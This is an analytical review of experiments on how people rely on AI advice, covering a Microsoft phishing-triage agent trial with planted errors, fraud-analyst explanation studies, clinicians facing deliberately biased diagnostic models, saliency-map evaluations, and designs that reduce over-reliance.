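Many companies ask employees to report suspected phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Someone in the SOC then has to check each report, and most of the emails are harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent does a first check, labeling each reported email malicious or not malicious and writing a short rationale, for example that the email contains a fake notice from the document-signing service DocuSign and a link to a suspicious domain. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this agent with 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft.

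The test emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. Each analyst judged 25 emails one at a time, using screenshots, lists of links and cleaned attachments, and could not go back to change an answer. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
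- The Blind group (59 analysts) saw the emails that the agent called malicious first, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.
- The Aware group (56 analysts) saw the emails in the same sorted order, with the agent's verdict on the screen and its rationale in a text file.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors to test how analysts respond to its mistakes. He reversed the verdict on ten malicious and five harmless emails and replaced each rationale with one that suited the false verdict. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 received the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He also made sure that nothing in the false rationale obviously contradicted the email.

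In every queue, the agent had wrongly cleared one malicious email and wrongly flagged one harmless email. It was right about the other 23, four of them malicious and 19 harmless. It therefore found four of the five attacks, and four of its five flags were correct. Both rates are 80%, which is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

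### Where the productivity gain came from

Bono calculated that the Aware group would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group if it had reviewed only the flagged emails. The Aware group actually judged all 25 emails, so the two groups' rates are based on different sets of emails. In Microsoft's product, analysts never see the emails the agent considers harmless, because the agent closes them.

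Much of the gain comes from opening fewer emails. About one in 8.5 of the original emails was malicious, so an analyst without the agent has to open 8.5 emails for each attack, compared with one if a perfect filter removed the harmless emails. Bono made the same calculation for the Blind group and attributes 83% of the gain to skipping emails that the agent cleared, and the other 17% to awareness of the agent, including its verdicts and rationales. Bono also describes the 83% as the effect of prioritizing the queue, but a reordered queue still contains every email, so analysts save this time only if they stop before the end.

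The 6.5-times gain assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. At the 80% rates that Microsoft measures internally, the gain falls to 5.0 times, and if 20% of the reported emails are malicious as well, it falls to 3.1 times. The Aware group was not reliably faster than the Control group when judging the whole queue, and it spent 53% longer on malicious emails.

The paper's table of these times contains a mistake. It gives the Aware group's average time per email as 2.8 seconds for malicious emails, 1.8 seconds for harmless ones and 50.5 seconds for all emails, but the overall average must lie between the other two. The numbers would fit if the first two were in minutes per email and the third was the total minutes for the whole queue, since 5 × 2.8 + 20 × 1.8 = 50. The paper does not confirm this reading.

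Bono also reports that accuracy improved by 77%, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of emails labelled malicious that were malicious) with recall (the share of malicious emails that were caught). This result is for the agent and the analyst together, after the agent has closed the emails it cleared. The agent flagged no harmless emails in the original sample, so precision had to be 100%. With an agent that is right at the 80% rates, F1 improves by 48%, all of it from fewer false alarms. Recall was 70% with the agent and 79% in the Control group, but after Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the difference could be due to chance.

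### How analysts handled the agent's mistakes

The table shows how often each group judged an email wrongly.

| Email and agent's verdict | Number in each queue | Control group wrong | Aware group wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, rightly flagged | 4 | 18% | 12% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, rightly cleared | 19 | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 1 | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |
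| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 1 | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who could see its verdict and rationale missed the attack (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% of those without the agent (about 9 of 52).

The Aware group was much more accurate overall. At these rates, its analysts make about four mistakes each in 25 emails, compared with about eight in the Control group. Nearly all of the improvement comes from mistaking fewer harmless emails for attacks. Analysts in both groups missed an average of about 0.9 of the five attacks in each queue. The Aware group missed fewer of the attacks that the agent had flagged but more of those the agent had cleared, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

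When the agent had wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of the Aware group and 48% of the Control group called it malicious. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the result is too imprecise to settle this. The Aware group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points lower than the Control group's to 24 points higher. The Control group flagged these emails more often than other harmless ones (48% against 35%), perhaps because a wrong "malicious" verdict looks credible only when the email is somewhat suspicious.

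Passing quickly over the cleared emails was over-reliance, but it was a sensible use of the Aware group's time under the experiment's rules. The group knew that only about 5% of these emails were malicious. Bono gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so calling a cleared email malicious was worthwhile only if an analyst thought the probability was above 20% (4 × 0.20 = 1 × 0.80). Pay also depended on speed, with the top tenth earning $85 and most others $35. A company that loses far more from a missed attack than from four false alarms would want analysts to look harder.

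Bono sees little benefit in showing analysts the emails that the agent clears, since they usually agree with it. However, 54% of the Aware group still caught the attack that the agent had cleared. If employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent finds 80% of the attacks, it wrongly clears about 24. At the trial's rates, analysts without the agent would catch 20 of these, and analysts who could see its verdicts would catch 13. If the agent closed them automatically, analysts would catch none. A SOC may still accept this to save time, but it first needs a reliable estimate of the agent's recall. The agent's perfect record in the original sample is weak evidence because it covers only 11 attacks.

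### Separating the advice from the explanation

Microsoft designed, ran and published this test of its own product. The false rationales were also artificial, since they were borrowed from other emails. A real agent that misjudges an email might write a rationale that reveals its mistake, or one that is more specific and therefore more persuasive.

The trial also cannot show whether the rationales caused harm. The Aware group differed from the Control group in the order of the emails, the verdicts, the rationales and the statement about the agent's accuracy. The Blind group could have shown how much the order contributed to the missed attacks, but the paper does not report its error rates. No group saw verdicts without rationales, so the "not malicious" verdicts alone could account for the whole rise from 17% to 46%.

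The rationales may even have helped, and more analysts might have missed the attack if they had seen only the verdict. The paper also does not report how many analysts opened the file containing the rationale, and the analysts at Sandia rarely opened theirs.

To separate the two, a trial would need a fourth group that sees the verdict but no rationale. Researchers have made this comparison in payment fraud.

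### Two experiments on payment fraud

Online retailers often use a model to score each order for fraud risk. The system approves orders with low scores and rejects those with very high ones, and human analysts decide the cases in between. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied this work at a retailer that used a model from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Three professional fraud analysts judged real past orders in three stages. The first stage showed only the order's details, the second added the model's score, and the third added an explanation.

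Each explanation listed the six features that had changed the score most, with those pointing towards fraud in red and those pointing away from it in green. The researchers computed these lists with LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which follows an order's path through each of the model's decision trees and records how each branch changes the prediction. They selected the orders so that half were fraudulent.

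| Information shown | Orders | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

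The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. However, the difference between the score alone and the score with an explanation was not statistically significant for any method. The analysts were most positive about TreeInterpreter, although they were slightly less accurate with it than with the other two.

The methods often explained the same score with different features. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their six features, or between one and two. One feature appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the methods, although such different lists might have led to different results if analysts had based their decisions on the listed features.

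Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and retailer, but made it more like the analysts' daily work. Only 15% of the orders were fraudulent, the real rate among orders that reach them. Analysts could also pass an order to a senior colleague, as they can in their jobs. The researchers assumed that the colleague would decide correctly after ten more minutes of work, and included those minutes in the average time.

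They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features chosen at random from the model, and the other listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of an internet address. If these helped as much as real explanations, the benefit could not come from the content of the real ones.

Accuracy is a poor measure when most orders are legitimate, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore calculated how much revenue wrong decisions cost the retailer, as a share of what it would have earned from perfect decisions. With the values they chose after consulting the analysts, the formula is

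$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,B+3\,M}{4\,L}$$

Here B is the total value of the legitimate orders that analysts rejected, M is the value of the fraudulent orders they approved, and L is the value of all legitimate orders. A rejected customer has a 50% chance of not completing the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning. The researchers value future purchases at three times the current one, so rejecting a legitimate order costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the order's value to include lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

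For example, if 15 of 100 orders are fraudulent and each order is for $100, analysts who reject ten legitimate orders and approve eight fraudulent ones have an accuracy of 82% and a regret of 9.4%. Rejecting five fewer legitimate orders would raise their accuracy to 87% and lower regret to 8.2%. Catching four more frauds instead would raise accuracy only to 86% but lower regret to 5.9%. Approving every order would give 85% accuracy but the highest regret, 13.2%.

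Each row of the results covers 500 orders.

| Information shown | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 s |
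| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 s |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. They rejected fewer legitimate orders but did not catch more fraud, so regret hardly changed. Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or the share of fraud caught. SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per order. The fake explanations led to much the same decisions as the real ones.

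The analysts said they were sure of their decision for 24% of orders with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With the fake explanations, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the information they received much worse. These differences in confidence and ratings did not affect how well they decided. They were most confident with LIME, which had the highest regret, although the difference in regret could be due to chance.

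In interviews, one analyst reported working faster after they stopped using explanations that didn't make sense. Another read and double-checked the explanations, which may account for some of the extra time. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the order, and information about how accurate similar explanations had been.

### Why the conclusions differ

Jesus and colleagues found that the score reduced accuracy and that explanations seemed to recover part of the loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the score helped and explanations added nothing, and they attribute the different results to their own study's more realistic design. In particular, analysts who expect little fraud may do badly when half the orders are fraudulent, and accuracy isn't directly comparable between samples with different shares of fraud.

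The mix of orders explains only part of the difference between the two experiments' results. If only 15% of the orders in the first experiment had been fraudulent, and the analysts had still caught the same share of fraud and rejected the same share of legitimate orders, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details alone and between 78% and 80% with explanations. These figures are close to those in the second experiment, 77% and between 81% and 83%. With the score alone, however, accuracy in the first experiment would have been 72%, compared with 82% in the second.

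Most of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from how the analysts performed with the score alone. In the first experiment, this stage covered only 200 orders, and on the few orders that all three analysts judged, they agreed no more often than by chance. An unusually bad result at this stage would have made the explanations look helpful by comparison. Other changes, such as the option to pass on an order, may also have contributed, but neither study tested them separately.

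The two experiments conflict less than their summaries suggest, because neither shows that explanations improved the analysts' decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier experiment found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran it, state that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

Both experiments used only three analysts, all that were available at the company, so they cannot show how other people would respond. The stages always came in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparison. The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions, whereas in their normal work feedback helps them learn which signals to trust. The second experiment had only about 75 fraudulent orders for each type of information. The share of fraud caught fell from 49% with the score alone to about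 39% with real explanations, and a sample this small could easily miss a real decline.

These results make it plausible that the verdict, rather than the rationale, caused most of the missed attacks in Microsoft's trial. They cannot confirm it, because the payment analysts saw a risk score for uncertain cases instead of a definite verdict, and lists of features instead of written reasons. The experiments also included no planted errors, so they measured the quality of decisions, not how many of the model's mistakes the analysts caught.

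### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* comes closer to the missing comparison, though with lay people. Each of the 240 participants judged whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. A language model advised them, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that its advice was right in 75% of cases. Three car experts had determined the right answers. Half the participants also read the model's written explanation.

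| | Without explanation | With explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% | 0.007 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% | 0.515 |

Participants with explanations made more correct decisions because they followed the advice more often and most of it was right. Following right advice more often added 0.75 × 4.7 = 3.5 percentage points to their accuracy, and rejecting wrong advice slightly less often subtracted about 0.6, for a net gain of 2.9 points. The explanations did not measurably help participants tell right advice from wrong.

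Another part of the experiment suggests how a rationale might make matters worse. Some participants also saw two assessments, one based on the photographs of the car and the other on its technical data. The researchers arranged the cases so that agreement between the two did not indicate whether the final advice was right, but participants still took it as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the share who followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share who rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%.

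Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share the same blind spots. The rationales of Microsoft's agent have a similar structure. One rationale clears an email because the sender's domain, the branding and the unsubscribe option all fit a genuine newsletter. An analyst might count these as three independent checks, even though one agent made all of them and a careful attacker can imitate them. However, the used-car experiment did not test security analysts or emails.

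### What the meta-analyses find

In their meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different kinds of task, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

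People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study in which AI alone identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and the two together with 69%. For photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

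Neither explaining the AI's decisions nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to performance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers pay less attention to both and instead study how to divide work between people and AI. This evidence on explanations is weaker than a randomised comparison, because experiments with explanations may also differ from those without them in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Explanations could also help in some settings and harm in others, producing an average effect of zero. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an earlier meta-analysis that addressed the question more directly. It found that AI advice improved performance and that explanations added nothing to that effect.

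A newer analysis by the same team, unlike the earlier one, found that people gained more from AI that explained its output than from AI that did not (p = 0.002). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

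The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some low p-values are likely by chance, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The result also concerns the gain over people working alone, which was larger when the AI was better than the people it advised. In those cases, explanations could increase the gain by persuading people to follow the AI more often, as they did in the used-car experiment, without helping them catch more of its mistakes.

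## Diagnosis with a biased model: whether explanations expose errors

Microsoft's phishing trial had no group that saw the agent's verdicts without its rationales. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared AI verdicts with and without explanations in medical diagnosis. They recruited professionals as participants and planted errors for them to catch. The results appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023.

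The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They had to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure, a dangerous form of breathlessness. It has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of these, and each condition needs a different treatment.

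### The experiment and its results

Each clinician judged nine written cases in an online survey. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results, and a chest X-ray. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases had no AI input, the next six came with an AI model's scores, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The model gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

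Three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used a biased one. trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the three biases. Each clinician met one of them:

- The model always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- It always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over.
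- It always rated COPD as likely if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

The standard model produced the scores for the other two diseases, and the participants did not know which kind of model they were seeing. The explanation was a saliency map, shown on the X-ray whenever a score was above 50.

The table shows the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

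| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard scores | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard scores with saliency maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased scores | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased scores with saliency maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw saliency maps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore rules out a full recovery of the lost accuracy, but the maps may have recovered up to two thirds of it, had no effect, or made the loss slightly worse. The apparent 1.5-point benefit with the standard model could also easily be due to chance.

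Most of the damage came from false alarms. The biased models reported diseases that patients did not have, and clinicians accepted many of these reports. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when a biased model misses a disease.

The researchers had expected the maps to help because the biased models' maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps for patients over 80 highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age but not of pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered such maps obvious and was surprised that participants still relied on the scores.

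One possible reason is that most participants were not looking for bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% had not known AI models could be systematically biased for certain groups of patients. Participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were not radiologists, who might understand the maps better.

### Later experiments with clinicians

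Specialist knowledge probably offers only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

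The Michigan group has since tried a different remedy, hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 259 clinicians and 45 cases of the same condition. After three cases without AI, 125 clinicians saw all the model's scores in six further cases. For the other 134, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the scores that were probably wrong.

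When the model was wrong, clinicians who saw its scores made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians without AI. Hiding the wrong scores recovered part of this loss, but clinicians then left more diseases untreated than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They seem to have taken the message shown when scores were hidden as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In acute respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

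This was also a favourable test of hiding predictions. Jabbour and colleagues chose which scores to hide by checking them against the patients' known diagnoses, then made the selection imperfect by adding correct scores, which were about 11% of the hidden total. A hospital does not know the diagnoses in advance, so it would hide incorrect scores less reliably.

Other experiments add to the evidence on explanations, but none repeats the 2023 comparison with a deliberately biased model:

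- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays gave a diagnosis, then saw the AI's verdict with a saliency map. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students it fell by 9.6. These figures combine the effects of the verdict and the map.
- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans each. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The last step was not a statistically significant gain.
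- *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) put intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward, where they prescribed treatment for six patients with sepsis. The physicians looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look longer at the explanations that might have shown what was wrong.

Some studies report better results but do not test whether explanations expose errors. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians diagnosed throat infections more accurately with explained AI advice than with a conventional clinical score, but the advice was correct in every case. The gain reflects the combined effect of the advice and the explanations, and clinicians could have achieved it by following the advice alone. Other studies record only opinions. The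 systematic review includes a survey in which 97 clinicians said they trusted saliency maps and found them easy to understand, but the participants in the 2023 experiment might well have said the same.

### How a saliency map is computed

The maps in the 2023 experiment came from a method called Grad-CAM. It applies to image models that contain many learned filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern. In the model's last filter layer, every filter produces a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first works out how much each filter matters for the score *y*, then adds up the grids:

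$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Here A is the response of filter *k* in the cell at row *i* and column *j*, and Z is the number of cells. The weight α is how much the score would change, on average, if the filter's response rose slightly. M is the brightness of the map in that cell.

Because the map sums the filters' weighted responses, it shows where the model responded but not what it responded to, which is the information a clinician needs most. Suppose one filter responds to the white haze that pneumonia produces and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to thin bone and has a weight of 0.25. A haze response of 2 gives a brightness of 0.5 × 2 = 1. A bone response of 4 in the same cell gives 0.25 × 4 = 1. The cell is equally bright in both cases, although only the haze is a sign of pneumonia.

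The formula also sets negative totals to zero, so the map leaves out regions that counted against the disease. The grid is coarse because many common models reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Ribs lie across the lungs on a chest X-ray, so one cell can easily contain both.

Bright ribs on the map could therefore mean that the model estimated the patient's age from the bones, that it detected something in the lung behind them, or that the map is imprecise. A clinician who already believes the score has little reason to choose the first interpretation.

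A map that highlights the right place can be even more misleading. Suppose a model learns to recognise a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The map will mark the correct side of the chest, and a radiologist may take this as confirmation. But the model will miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

### Testing the maps themselves

A developer can check whether a saliency map depends on the model at all before asking whether people understand it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. They recomputed the map after each step and compared it with the original. A model with random weights has lost what it learned, so a map that explains the model should change a great deal.

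Randomizing the model's layers changed the maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharp, attractive outlines, stayed much the same even after the upper layers had become random. Such a map mostly traces the edges in the image. It looks convincing because the edges belong to the object the viewer sees, but it would look similar for a model that had learned nothing about the object.

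Passing this test is a minimum requirement. It shows that a map responds to the model's weights, but not that it represents them correctly or that a person can interpret it. Grad-CAM passed, but its maps did not help the clinicians in Michigan avoid the biased model's errors.

Another approach compares the maps with regions that radiologists outlined by hand. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist outlines 20 square centimetres, the map highlights 30, and the two overlap by 10, the score is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%.

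In *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven saliency methods on ten kinds of abnormality. They also had a separate group of radiologists mark the same images to see how well radiologists agree. Grad-CAM generally located the abnormalities better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

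Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) combined both approaches in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They checked whether the maps from eight methods agreed with radiologists' markings and whether the maps changed when they randomized the model's weights. They also checked whether the maps stayed similar when they retrained the model and when they used a model with a different design. Every method failed at least one of the four checks.

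Poor agreement with radiologists does not prove that a map is unfaithful, just as agreement with the Tallinn analysts did not prove that an explanation was faithful. A low score means that the map, the model or both are focused on the wrong part of the image, but we cannot tell which from the comparison alone. Either way, the map is a poor guide for a hospital that wants to use it to locate disease.

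### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The Michigan researchers could recognise the biases in the maps because they had planted them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help a developer who receives an unfamiliar model and does not know what to look for. A spurious correlation is a shortcut, like the file headers that identified VPN traffic.

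The researchers created such shortcuts deliberately. For example, in training a model to estimate a child's age group from hand X-rays, they added a hospital's text tag to every image of a child before puberty. They also used two other signals, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur of the background.

To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images without the tag that the model had placed in other age groups, added the tag, and counted how many moved to the pre-puberty group. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% moved and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for any of the three signals. They then compared the explanations of spurious and normal models in three situations:

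- If the developer suspects the tag, she can examine an image that contains it. Saliency maps and similar methods usually highlighted a visible signal such as the tag or the stripes, but they did worse with the blur.
- If she suspects nothing, she will probably examine ordinary images without the tag. The methods could not reliably distinguish the spurious model from the normal one there.
- If she examines a normal model on an image that happens to contain the tag, a map may highlight the tag even though the model ignores it, which is a false alarm.

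The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw a saliency map, others saw the training images that had most influenced the result, and others saw scores for named concepts such as "stripes". A control group saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped participants detect a shortcut if they had not been warned about it. For participants who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only when the shortcut was visible.

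In Ribeiro and colleagues' early test of LIME, most students did notice the snow behind the wolves. The results are compatible because snow is much easier to spot than a faint blur or a bone density that only a radiologist would notice. Snow filled the background of every wolf photograph, and any viewer knows that it is not part of a wolf.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges part of the finding. It argues that the earlier measures give results that are hard to interpret and to compare between methods, and proposes measuring how well a computer can tell from the explanations alone whether they came from a spurious or a normal model. By this measure, explanations often contained a good deal of information about unknown shortcuts, but in a form that people usually could not see. A developer might therefore use software to search many explanations for differences, but a clinician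 looking at one X-ray could not.

### When checking becomes cheaper

Explanations reduce over-reliance in some experiments. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. Someone who receives a suggestion can accept it, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the suggestion. The explanation will expose errors only if checking this way takes clearly less effort than doing the task alone.

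In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. In easy mazes, it made little difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, because they could find the way themselves. In hard mazes, where checking the path was much faster than finding the way, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to follow. Over-reliance also fell when participants could earn more for correct answers.

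This account fits the medical results. A bright patch on an X-ray does not make it easier for a clinician to check for pneumonia, because she still has to read the X-ray and consider the symptoms. The account also fits an experiment in which reading the explanation took longer than doing the task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people whether tutors' comments to students were good examples of praise. A language model advised them and was right in 80% of cases.

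| | Average time (tutors / others) | Accuracy (tutors / others) | Wrong answers where the AI was wrong (tutors / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.7 s / 7.2 s | 70% / 71% | 52% / 54% |
| AI verdict | 5.9 s / 6.9 s | 70% / 74% | 66% / 76% |
| AI verdict and written reasons | 10.3 s / 11.9 s | 73% / 75% | 75% / 80% |

Written reasons added several seconds per comment and increased over-reliance, without significantly improving accuracy. Highlighting the relevant words in the comment also took longer but did not increase over-reliance. The tutors followed the AI less than the others did, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also missed some of its correct answers.

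A different approach is to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think*. The 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some committed to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise it. Others had to wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also gave less help to people who do not enjoy demanding thought, who may need it most.

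The wording of a model's advice can also matter, and changing it doesn't require explaining how the model works. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) tested how clinicians and lay people responded to calls to a crisis hotline. They were more likely to send the police to Black and Muslim men when a biased model recommended a response. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI.

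### Showing evidence

In the maze, people can check an explanation by seeing whether the path reaches the exit. Most decisions can't be checked this way, but a system can still show people the documents behind its answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of explanation for fact-checking in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. A language model called each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. About half of its answers were wrong. Participants could use the model's answer or say that the claim needed more research.

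One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a control group read neither. All three groups could open two source documents with a click, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's answer when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
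| Used the AI's answer when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often participants used the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who read explanations were less likely to open all the documents. They used the explanation as a summary, which saves effort but is risky if the summary is selective. Still, they did not accept more wrong answers than the control group, perhaps because each explanation quoted the documents and they could easily compare the two. Some participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way.

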